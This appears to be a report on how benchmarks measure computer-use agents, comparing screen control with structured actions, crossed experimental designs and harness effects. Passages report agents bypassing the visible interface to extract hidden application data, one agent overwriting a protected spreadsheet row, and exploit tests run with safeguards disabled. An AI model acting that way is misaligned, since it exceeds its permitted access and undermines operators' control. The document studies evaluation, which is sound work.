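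Many deployed agents can use both structured actions and screen control. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that can click, type, run bash commands, call outside services and ask the user a question, all within one task. On computer tasks, clicks and commands are its two most common actions. It sends several actions in one reply more than 40% of the time. Some benchmarks now allow similar combinations. The test behind the *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025) lets agents use MCP functions alongside the screen, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine the screen, the command line, code and a browser.

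An agent limited to screen control can sometimes reach a command line through the screen. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) includes a recorded task in which an agent with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard opened a terminal, typed scripts to make an animation, and returned to the presentation program to check the result. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long desktop tasks, GPT-5.5 saw the desktop only as screenshots but used 78% of its action budget on code, file operations and API calls.

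These shortcuts carry risks. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 was supposed to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. It edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. A company may therefore have good reasons to keep an agent away from the command line, even when its software allows access.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the workplace. It is false if the deployed agent has the same functions as the tested one, as is common in programming and other work with good developer tools, but true for CapCut, many phone apps, and anywhere security rules forbid agents from running commands.

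### How well agents now use a screen

The second premise was clearly true in 2024. When XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* came out that year, with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, the best agent completed about 12% of them and people completed about 72%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for a later version of the test. The results below come from agents that worked from screenshots, without separate coding actions, and had up to 100 steps per task:

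| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The highest score in the table is 90.2%, from an agent that could also use coding actions. That agent ran a different system from Claude Fable 5, so the four-point gap between them doesn't measure the value of code. But such a small gap makes it unlikely that using the screen alone is a large disadvantage.

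Newer models score higher still. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the full set. GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% over five runs at its low reasoning setting, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The human score of 72% comes from the original 2024 test, so it is only a rough comparison for these results.

An agent can do some OSWorld tasks by opening a terminal, so the benchmark doesn't purely measure skill with a mouse. But agents have also become much better at finding controls on the screen. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this on screenshots of professional software, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Structured tests don't require agents to find controls on the screen, a skill that agents mostly lacked in 2024 but that the best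 agents now mostly have.

### What agents still find hard on a screen

Some screen tasks require putting a control into an exact state, such as setting a slider to a certain value or picking a date. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this by giving them one screenshot and asking for the point where they would click or release the mouse. The best of eight models, the small open model UGround-7B, reached the exact state 22.8% of the time on average and 32.8% of the time on web pages. Models found the control much more often than they found the part of it that changes the value. When GPT-4o marked the likely target area for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini's success rate rose by 14.9 points.

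These results are weak evidence about current agents. The larger models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old, and the open models had at most 9 billion parameters. The test also didn't let agents correct their mistakes. In use, an agent that drags a slider to 78% instead of 80% can see the mistake and fix it.

To make that correction, the agent has to understand what its action changed. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests this with 2,013 examples from about 15 applications. In most of them, the model sees the screen before and after an action and has to identify the action. In the others, it puts three screenshots in order. The best model got the whole order right about 65% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing on the standard version. The test is harder than real use in one respect, because a working agent sees its screenshots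 in order and knows what it just did. Still, an agent that confuses "before" with "after" may not notice that a click failed.

Timing is another problem. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. The agent sees the close button, but it has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person closes such a pop-up easily. Agents can also misjudge how long software takes to respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between agent and desktop, which cut the average time on the computer's side of each task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. GPT-6 Astra's tasks then took longer overall, 99 seconds instead of 90. In one case, it opened a "Save As" window, got a screenshot from before the window appeared, and didn't request another until 5.8 seconds later.

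### Whether screen skills decide the outcome

OSWorld 2.0 gives the best evidence on the third premise. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. One task, filing an expense claim, requires the agent to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account and charges on a bank's website, recover the employee's details from an old report, and revise the claim if a new email arrives. A task counts as complete only if the result passes every check, and tasks have an average of 27 checks.

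Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original study, completing 20.6% of the tasks, but it completes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. The strict marking explains some of the drop. If each task had 27 checks and an agent had an independent 94% chance of passing each one, it would complete about 19% of the tasks. But on the tasks it didn't complete, Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the available credit on average, so it typically missed much more than one detail.

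The researchers read the agents' logs and found that agents forgot constraints from the instructions, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They concluded that basic screen control and coding were not the main problem. In one task, a chat message changed a purchasing rule while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old rule. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes.

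Agents that don't use a screen can fail in the same ways. The *Civilization* agents in CivBench acted only through functions, and they also neglected to check for new threats and left their plans unfinished. Such problems can appear in a long structured test with changing information and go unnoticed in a short screen test. Qwen-UI-Agent, which can use commands as well as clicks, completed 79.5% of OSWorld-Verified but only 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0. Short, tidy tasks may cause much of the overstatement that seems to come from structured actions.

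The screen still matters, however. The study also found that only 11% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were easy for agents, while 44% were hard. The researchers attribute this mainly to perception and timing, as with the drifting pop-up. That fits poorly with their statement that failures are not about the screen, but both can be true if agents can handle basic clicking and have trouble with unusual screens. Reading the screen may also contribute to agents forgetting their instructions. Locating things on it was their most common activity, ahead of carrying out actions or checking results, and could distract them. The study didn't run the same tasks with structured actions, so it can't show how many the agents would have completed without a screen.

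Scores have risen since June 2026. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists 32.0% of tasks completed for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, both still under half. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for the Fable run, and the benchmark changed in August, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the 20.6%. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) notes that the official table had not changed between June and early September.

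### Speed

A structured test can predict success well but still be misleading about speed. In OpenComputer, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about as successful with commands as with the screen, but it was much faster with commands.

On average, screen agents are no longer slow by human standards. GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds per task on the OSWorld subset. On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, with more reasoning, it earned 75.0% of the available credit in about 15 minutes per task, at a cost of $7.39. OpenAI reports 72.6% in about 40 minutes, from a simulation with different settings. Both times are well below the 1.6 hours a person typically needs, though the person would normally finish the job.

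The way an agent sends its actions also affects its speed. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply, its score on the OSWorld subset stayed at 91.6%, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. More reasoning can also save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 268 seconds per task at its middle reasoning setting but 492 at its lowest, because there it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations.

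Extra minutes rarely matter for an overnight report, but they matter when a customer is waiting, and even a few seconds can be too long when the screen is changing.

### Reading a score as a forecast

The fourth premise concerns how people interpret the scores. A planning score of 80% overstates what an agent can do if a manager takes it to mean that the agent will finish 80% of the office's work, but not if the manager reads it as a measure of planning alone.

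Screen tests can also overstate what agents can do in use. OSWorld-Verified uses real desktop software, but XLANG Lab and its collaborators warn that a score of 83.5% makes desktop work look largely solved when agents rarely complete long jobs. To predict how an agent will perform in an office, a manager needs a test with similar tasks, tools and permissions. If the agent will control the office's software by calling functions, a structured test with long, realistic tasks could predict its performance better than a screen test with two-minute tasks.

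### Scores that are too low

An interface can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Peng showed this by removing most of the documentation for the functions in the ten open-source programs, leaving only each function's address and request type. With the same functions and goals, Claude Opus 4.8 then completed 50 of the 58 tasks, down from 56. Most of the new failures involved functions that needed details the agent couldn't guess.

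A badly designed function can also make a capable agent fail. To change a setting in the photo program Immich, an agent had to resend the program's entire configuration in the right form. Opus 4.8 tried four times and got an error each time, and the two other models that Peng tested also failed. The models may still have known which setting to change.

Scores from screen control have similar problems. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote a program that records which clicks and key presses actually reach an application, and used it to find input errors in several widely used tools for testing agents. An agent can choose the right key and lose credit because the tool sends the wrong one. Scores also depend on the harness. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% on the OSWorld subset through a direct connection and 75.6% in OpenAI's Codex harness. At medium effort, the order reversed, with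 75.6% through the direct connection and 67.6% in Codex.

An agent that succeeds without help from the interface has shown that it can do the task. A failure is harder to interpret because it can result from a missing function, a poor description or a faulty mouse driver. A test can therefore fail to show an agent's strategic skill, as happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Sokoban* from screenshots.

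### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A score that is too low usually means that somebody misses out on a useful tool. The error is more serious when the test is meant to detect a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, because a developer might release the model without the safeguards it needs.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that can complete at least half of a set of attacks, and a model completes 30% with a mouse and 65% with a command line. A test that used only the mouse would suggest that the model is safe to release without them, but an attacker would use the command line. Attackers can also write missing functions, repair a faulty harness and try again. The test should therefore measure how well the model does with the best tools an attacker could realistically give it.

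Developers already apply this reasoning to safeguards. OpenAI turned off GPT-6 Astra's production safeguards to test its ability to attack software, and the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The launch version refuses to write such attacks, so testing it would have measured its refusals rather than its skill. An awkward interface can similarly conceal ability, though unintentionally.

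An agent given only a screen may still act by other means. In 216 runs of OSWorld 2.0 by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. For example, an agent might use a browser's programming tools to read information that it was supposed to find on the page. A low score for clicking is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't do a task, because it may find another way.

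Structured tests can also exaggerate danger. Like the imaginary `win_game()` command, a function that did the hardest part of an attack would make the agent look more capable than it is, which would be misleading unless attackers had the same function. Reporting only the best score from many interfaces also inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Retesting the best interface on new tasks would reduce that error.

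## Evaluation designs that separate strategy from perception and control

A screen agent has to read the state, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and its score depends on all three. To learn how much each one matters, researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks several times, replacing its perception or its control with code they know works.

### The crossed design

A *crossed design* tests every combination of two changes. Here, the agent either reads the screen itself or gets correct facts from an oracle component, and it acts through either raw GUI control or structured actions. That makes four conditions, with the same model, tasks, advice and time limits in each. Suppose an agent plays 100 games of a city-building game in each condition and wins this many (the numbers are invented):

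| | Raw control | Structured control |
|---|---|---|
| Own perception | 30 | 40 |
| Oracle perception | 45 | 75 |

Oracle perception adds 15 wins if the agent uses a mouse and 35 if it uses structured actions. Structured control adds 10 wins if the agent reads the screen itself and 30 if it has the oracle. Together they add 45 wins, which is 20 more than the 15 and 10 that they add separately. This extra amount is the *interaction*:

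75 − 45 − 40 + 30 = 20

An interaction like this makes sense because correct facts don't help the agent much if it then clicks the wrong button, and neither do reliable commands if it has misread the map.

Because of the interaction, the share of the agent's failures attributed to perception depends on whether the researchers fix perception or control first. Of the 45 wins that the two aids add, perception accounts for 15 (33%) if it is fixed first and 35 (78%) if it is fixed second. The lower figure is relevant to someone improving the vision of an agent that will keep using a mouse, and the higher one to someone deciding whether a structured agent could manage with screenshots. Averaging the two gives 56%, but this treats both orders as equally important.

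An experiment with fewer conditions can miss this. In their paired GameWorld runs, Ouyang and colleagues kept the screenshots and changed only the controls. That comparison corresponds to the top row, where control appears to contribute almost nothing. Reading the logs doesn't solve the problem either. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of phone agents, sorts failures into categories such as planning and grounding, but needs another category for runs in which both contributed.

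The agent in the example still loses 25 games with both aids. Those losses are the best evidence about its strategy, though some could come from poor memory or invalid orders.

### A crossed design in Minecraft

Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCraft*, ran a real crossed design with four current models in *Minecraft*. The agents attempted eight stages of the survival game, from gathering wood to fighting the dragon at the end, and scored the percentage of checkpoints they reached in each. They saw either screenshots or a text description of their surroundings. They acted with either a keyboard and mouse or functions for simple actions such as mining a block. The game paused while they chose. The last column applies the interaction formula to the averages:

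| Model | Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | Text, keyboard and mouse | Screenshots, functions | Text, functions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 81.0 | +48.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.8 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 75.7 | +47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.0 | 42.2 | 29.8 | 70.5 | +19.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 21.4 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 45.2 | −2.9 |

Claude gained nothing from the text alone and did slightly worse with the functions alone, but the two together more than doubled its score. Anyone who had tested each change only separately would have concluded that neither perception nor control was limiting its score. For GLM-5.3-flash, text doubled the score, and functions added almost nothing with or without the text.

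Each model played each stage only once per condition, so differences of a few points mean little. In the condition with screenshots and functions, the agent still had to pick its targets by pixel coordinates, and its screenshots came from a spectator's view without the game's normal display. This may have lowered the scores in that condition and exaggerated the interaction. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect for Claude, because Claude's score in that condition would have to rise from 32.6 to about 81 for the interaction to disappear.

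Some of GPT-6 Astra's gain with text and functions may also come from persistence. When it used screenshots, keyboard and mouse, it ended all eight runs before time ran out. With text and functions, it finished four stages and gave up on the other four.

The text also evidently left out something useful that the screenshots contained. Claude scored 55.8 when it used the keyboard and mouse with screenshots and a short text summary of its position, health and inventory, compared with 38.6 from text alone. An aid meant to give an agent perfect perception should add correct information without removing any.

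Xie and colleagues also tested more powerful functions that find paths, gather materials in bulk and fight the dragon automatically. With the game running in real time, these functions raised Claude's average on the survival stages from 51.2 to 98.9. On 20 maps made by players, with challenges such as mazes and puzzles, they raised it only from 28.4 to 39.6. The functions were written for the survival game, so much of the near-perfect score probably reflects the programmers' knowledge of that game. Testing the same functions on tasks they weren't designed for is a simple way to detect this.

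### Programs that play games

An oracle component can also show how errors pass from one skill to the next. PlayScriptBench, the November 2026 benchmark described in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, has 16 browser games, including *Snake*, *Tetris* and *Flappy Bird*. The finished program plays without further help from the model, which builds it in stages:

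1. It explores by writing a script that tries out the controls and takes screenshots, which it then summarises.
2. It writes a perception function, `perceive(frame)`, that turns a screenshot into facts such as the player's position.
3. It builds an interface, a set of functions that answer useful questions about those facts, such as which obstacle is nearest.
4. It writes the strategy, a function called `play(env)` that uses the interface to choose actions.

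The oracle that the researchers supply for the main results replaces both the perception and the interface code. They can also switch back to the model's code. They tested 13 models with the correct code and ran further comparisons on two of them:

| What the strategy program uses | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct perception and correct interface | 0.255 | 0.600 |
| Correct perception, no interface | 0.036 | 0.120 |
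| The model's own perception and interface | 0.013 | 0.052 |

On this scale, 0 is the lowest score any of the 13 models achieved in a game and 1 is the highest, so 0.600 doesn't mean 60% of a perfect score. (The paper's main results give Qwen 0.562 for the same condition.)

Both models lost more than 90% of their score when they had to rely on their own code. The researchers attribute this to perception errors, but the switch also replaces the interface. In the middle row, both models lost at least 80% of their score without the interface even though perception was still correct, which suggests that the interface matters a great deal. The interface may also contain some of the strategy. The prompt includes an instruction to keep decisions out of it, but one of the paper's example functions is `is_jump_safe()`, whose output nearly determines whether to jump.

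The collapse also doesn't show that the models couldn't read the screen, because writing reliable vision software is a different skill. GPT-5.6 Luna's perception code got 79% of the facts right, but a fixed program can't detect that it has mistaken a pipe for the background, and one such error can ruin every later decision. When Qwen instead looked at a new screenshot before each action, it scored 0.357 on the same games, about seven times the score of the program built entirely from its own code.

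PlayScriptBench also reports a joint score, which multiplies each model's accuracy at perception and interface-building by its strategy score with the correct code. The joint score is 0.134 for GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times the 0.013 it scored using all its own code, and 0.265 for Qwen, five times its score with its own code. Multiplying separately measured skills therefore can't replace running the whole system.

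Researchers can make an oracle gradually worse to see how accurate perception has to be. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of agents in simulated physical environments, GPT-5.2 completed 74% of 45 tasks with a correct list of visible objects. It completed 72% when the researchers randomly removed a fifth of the objects from the list, 64% when they removed two fifths, and 62% when a real vision model supplied the list. The researchers attribute the last result to the vision model's systematic errors. An agent may later notice an object that was omitted at random, but not one that the vision model never recognises. Testing with random omissions can therefore make a planner look more robust than it is.

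Oracles require access to the software's internal data, which researchers often don't have. Without it, researchers can still replace one of the agent's components with a better one. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) added a specialised grounding model to agents built on general language models, and the agents completed many more tasks. Those general models were very poor at grounding, so current agents would probably gain less.

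### Checks on a structured score

A crossed design doesn't show whether the structured interface itself was fair. Several cheaper checks can help:

| Check | What it can rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A random player and a scripted player use the same actions | The interface or scoring makes success easy without good judgment | Some programming, then very cheap runs |
| People use the same interface | The human lead or deficit comes from a different interface | Paid time, including practice |
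| Researchers audit action coverage | The agent failed because a command was missing or broken | Working through every task and testing every command |
| Researchers reword the observations and instructions | The result depends on one particular wording | A full set of runs for each version |
| Researchers count invalid actions | The agent lost because the software rejected its orders | Almost nothing if the logs exist |

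A random player can show where a test awards points without requiring skill. In *CogArena* (2026), which runs AI agents through psychology experiments, a script that pressed random valid keys averaged 31.3 on the overall score, partly because it always reached the end. After an audit, the designers tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that random play had passed too easily. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), by contrast, a player choosing at random from the legal actions averaged only 0.8% across ten board games, so a list of legal moves helped very little by itself. A player using simple rules scored 10.0%, and one that searched ahead scored 44.6%.

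A script can show which tasks need judgment. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tests models as the software behind a transit information kiosk. A script that called the kiosk's functions in a fixed order scored 77.1 overall, compared with 56.7 for Mistral Nemo 12B. The script scored 93.5 on finding routes but only 52.1 on questions involving time, so a high score on routes is weak evidence that a model can reason. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the script read some details from data fields.

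*STOCKTAKE* combines a scripted player with its ideal statistical reasoner. The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a failing supplier, affect deliveries. The script ignores every warning sign and orders enough each week to reach a fixed target. If C is the total cost, an agent's skill is

skill = (C_script − C_agent) / (C_script − C_reasoner)

so 0 matches the script and 1 matches the reasoner. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.49, but Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, worse than ignoring the warnings. All four models correctly identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems in their written reasons, usually within a week. The weaker two apparently knew what was wrong and responded badly, for instance by paying too much for extra protection. The reasoner does have one advantage over the models, since it knows the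 exact probabilities behind the simulation.

People need practice with a text interface before their scores are informative, because someone reading JSON for the first time will mostly be learning the format. Redrawing the text as a map would make the test more pleasant but would bring back the difference in interface that the test was meant to remove. An informal trial, like DeepMind's with its *StarCraft II* interface, isn't enough.

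A coverage audit should include a working solution for each task, written with only the commands the agent has. The repair of the desktop commands in *GUI vs. CLI* shows why this matters and why new commands need testing on fresh tasks.

Prompt wording can produce what looks like a perception effect. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) tested models on Chinese chess endgames. With the full interface, the model saw the board after every move and could test moves in advance. In the "blindfold" version, it saw the board once and then had to keep track of it. On a selected set of positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 51.7% of games with the full interface and 20.0% blindfolded. GPT-5.5 fell from 50.8% to 9.5%.

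But the blindfold prompt also described the normal opening position, although the games started from endgames. About 70% of the illegal moves that blindfolded models tried on their first turn would have been legal from that opening. A bug also made both versions report that no move gave check. Chai and colleagues repeated the test with the bug fixed and nearly identical prompts. Gemini then won 48.3% of games with the full interface and 41.7% without the extra help, while GPT-5.5 won 39.7% and 38.1%. The researchers had chosen positions that each model had already won with the full interface, which inflated the original gap somewhat, but the missing board did not cause most of the blindfold effect.

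With the full interface, Qwen 3.7 Max won 6.2% of its games and lost 25.5% of them because it gave an invalid command or none at all. GPT-5.5 lost no games this way.

### How much the harness changes a score

The same model can score differently on the same tasks when the harness changes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites an experiment on GAIA, a test of general assistants, in which changing the harness moved the same model's score by up to 28 points.

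Differences like these are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's average score on 15 customer-service tasks ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 depending on the harness. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score went from 0.733 to 0.867 when the test was repeated with the same harness.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged as a baseline. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. No harness was consistently best.

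There were exceptions. The harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses. The harnesses also differed in cost, by a factor of three to four for one model.

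*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) likewise found small effects across three models, three harnesses and 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

These results suggest that scores may differ by no more than chance between mature coding harnesses, which all give the agent a working command shell. They don't show that a harness for a game or a phone has little effect on scores. A harness that lacks something essential can greatly lower a score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one coding harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

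Liu and Han's reruns also indicate how many tasks a comparison needs. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445, they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. If screen agents vary as much from run to run, a study would need more than 445 tasks to reliably detect a four-point gap between interfaces.

### What a report should state

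*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If they ran in the same harness, the scores compare the models. If each had a harness tuned for it, they compare two complete systems. A report should say which comparison it intends, and *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) adds that leaderboards should require the exact versions of the harness, the environment and the tasks. For a test that uses structured actions, a reader also needs to know:

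- what the agent saw at each step, what it had to ask for, and whether this came from screenshots or from the software's own data
- which actions it could take, and which decisions the code behind them made
- whether the software waited, and how many steps and how much time the agent had
- the full prompt, including any strategic advice
- the model's reasoning setting, and whether the harness kept notes or a map for it
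- how many runs there were, and how much the score changed when the researchers repeated one
- how many of the necessary operations the commands covered, and how often the software rejected an order
- what a random player, a scripted player and people scored, and which interface the people used

Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average of 81% of the checkpoints in eight *Minecraft* stages, with one two-hour attempt at each. It ran in Claude Code 2.1.306 at medium reasoning effort. It read the game's state as text and acted through functions for simple actions such as mining a block, while the tools kept a map and notes for it. The game paused while it was thinking. When it used screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, it reached 38%.
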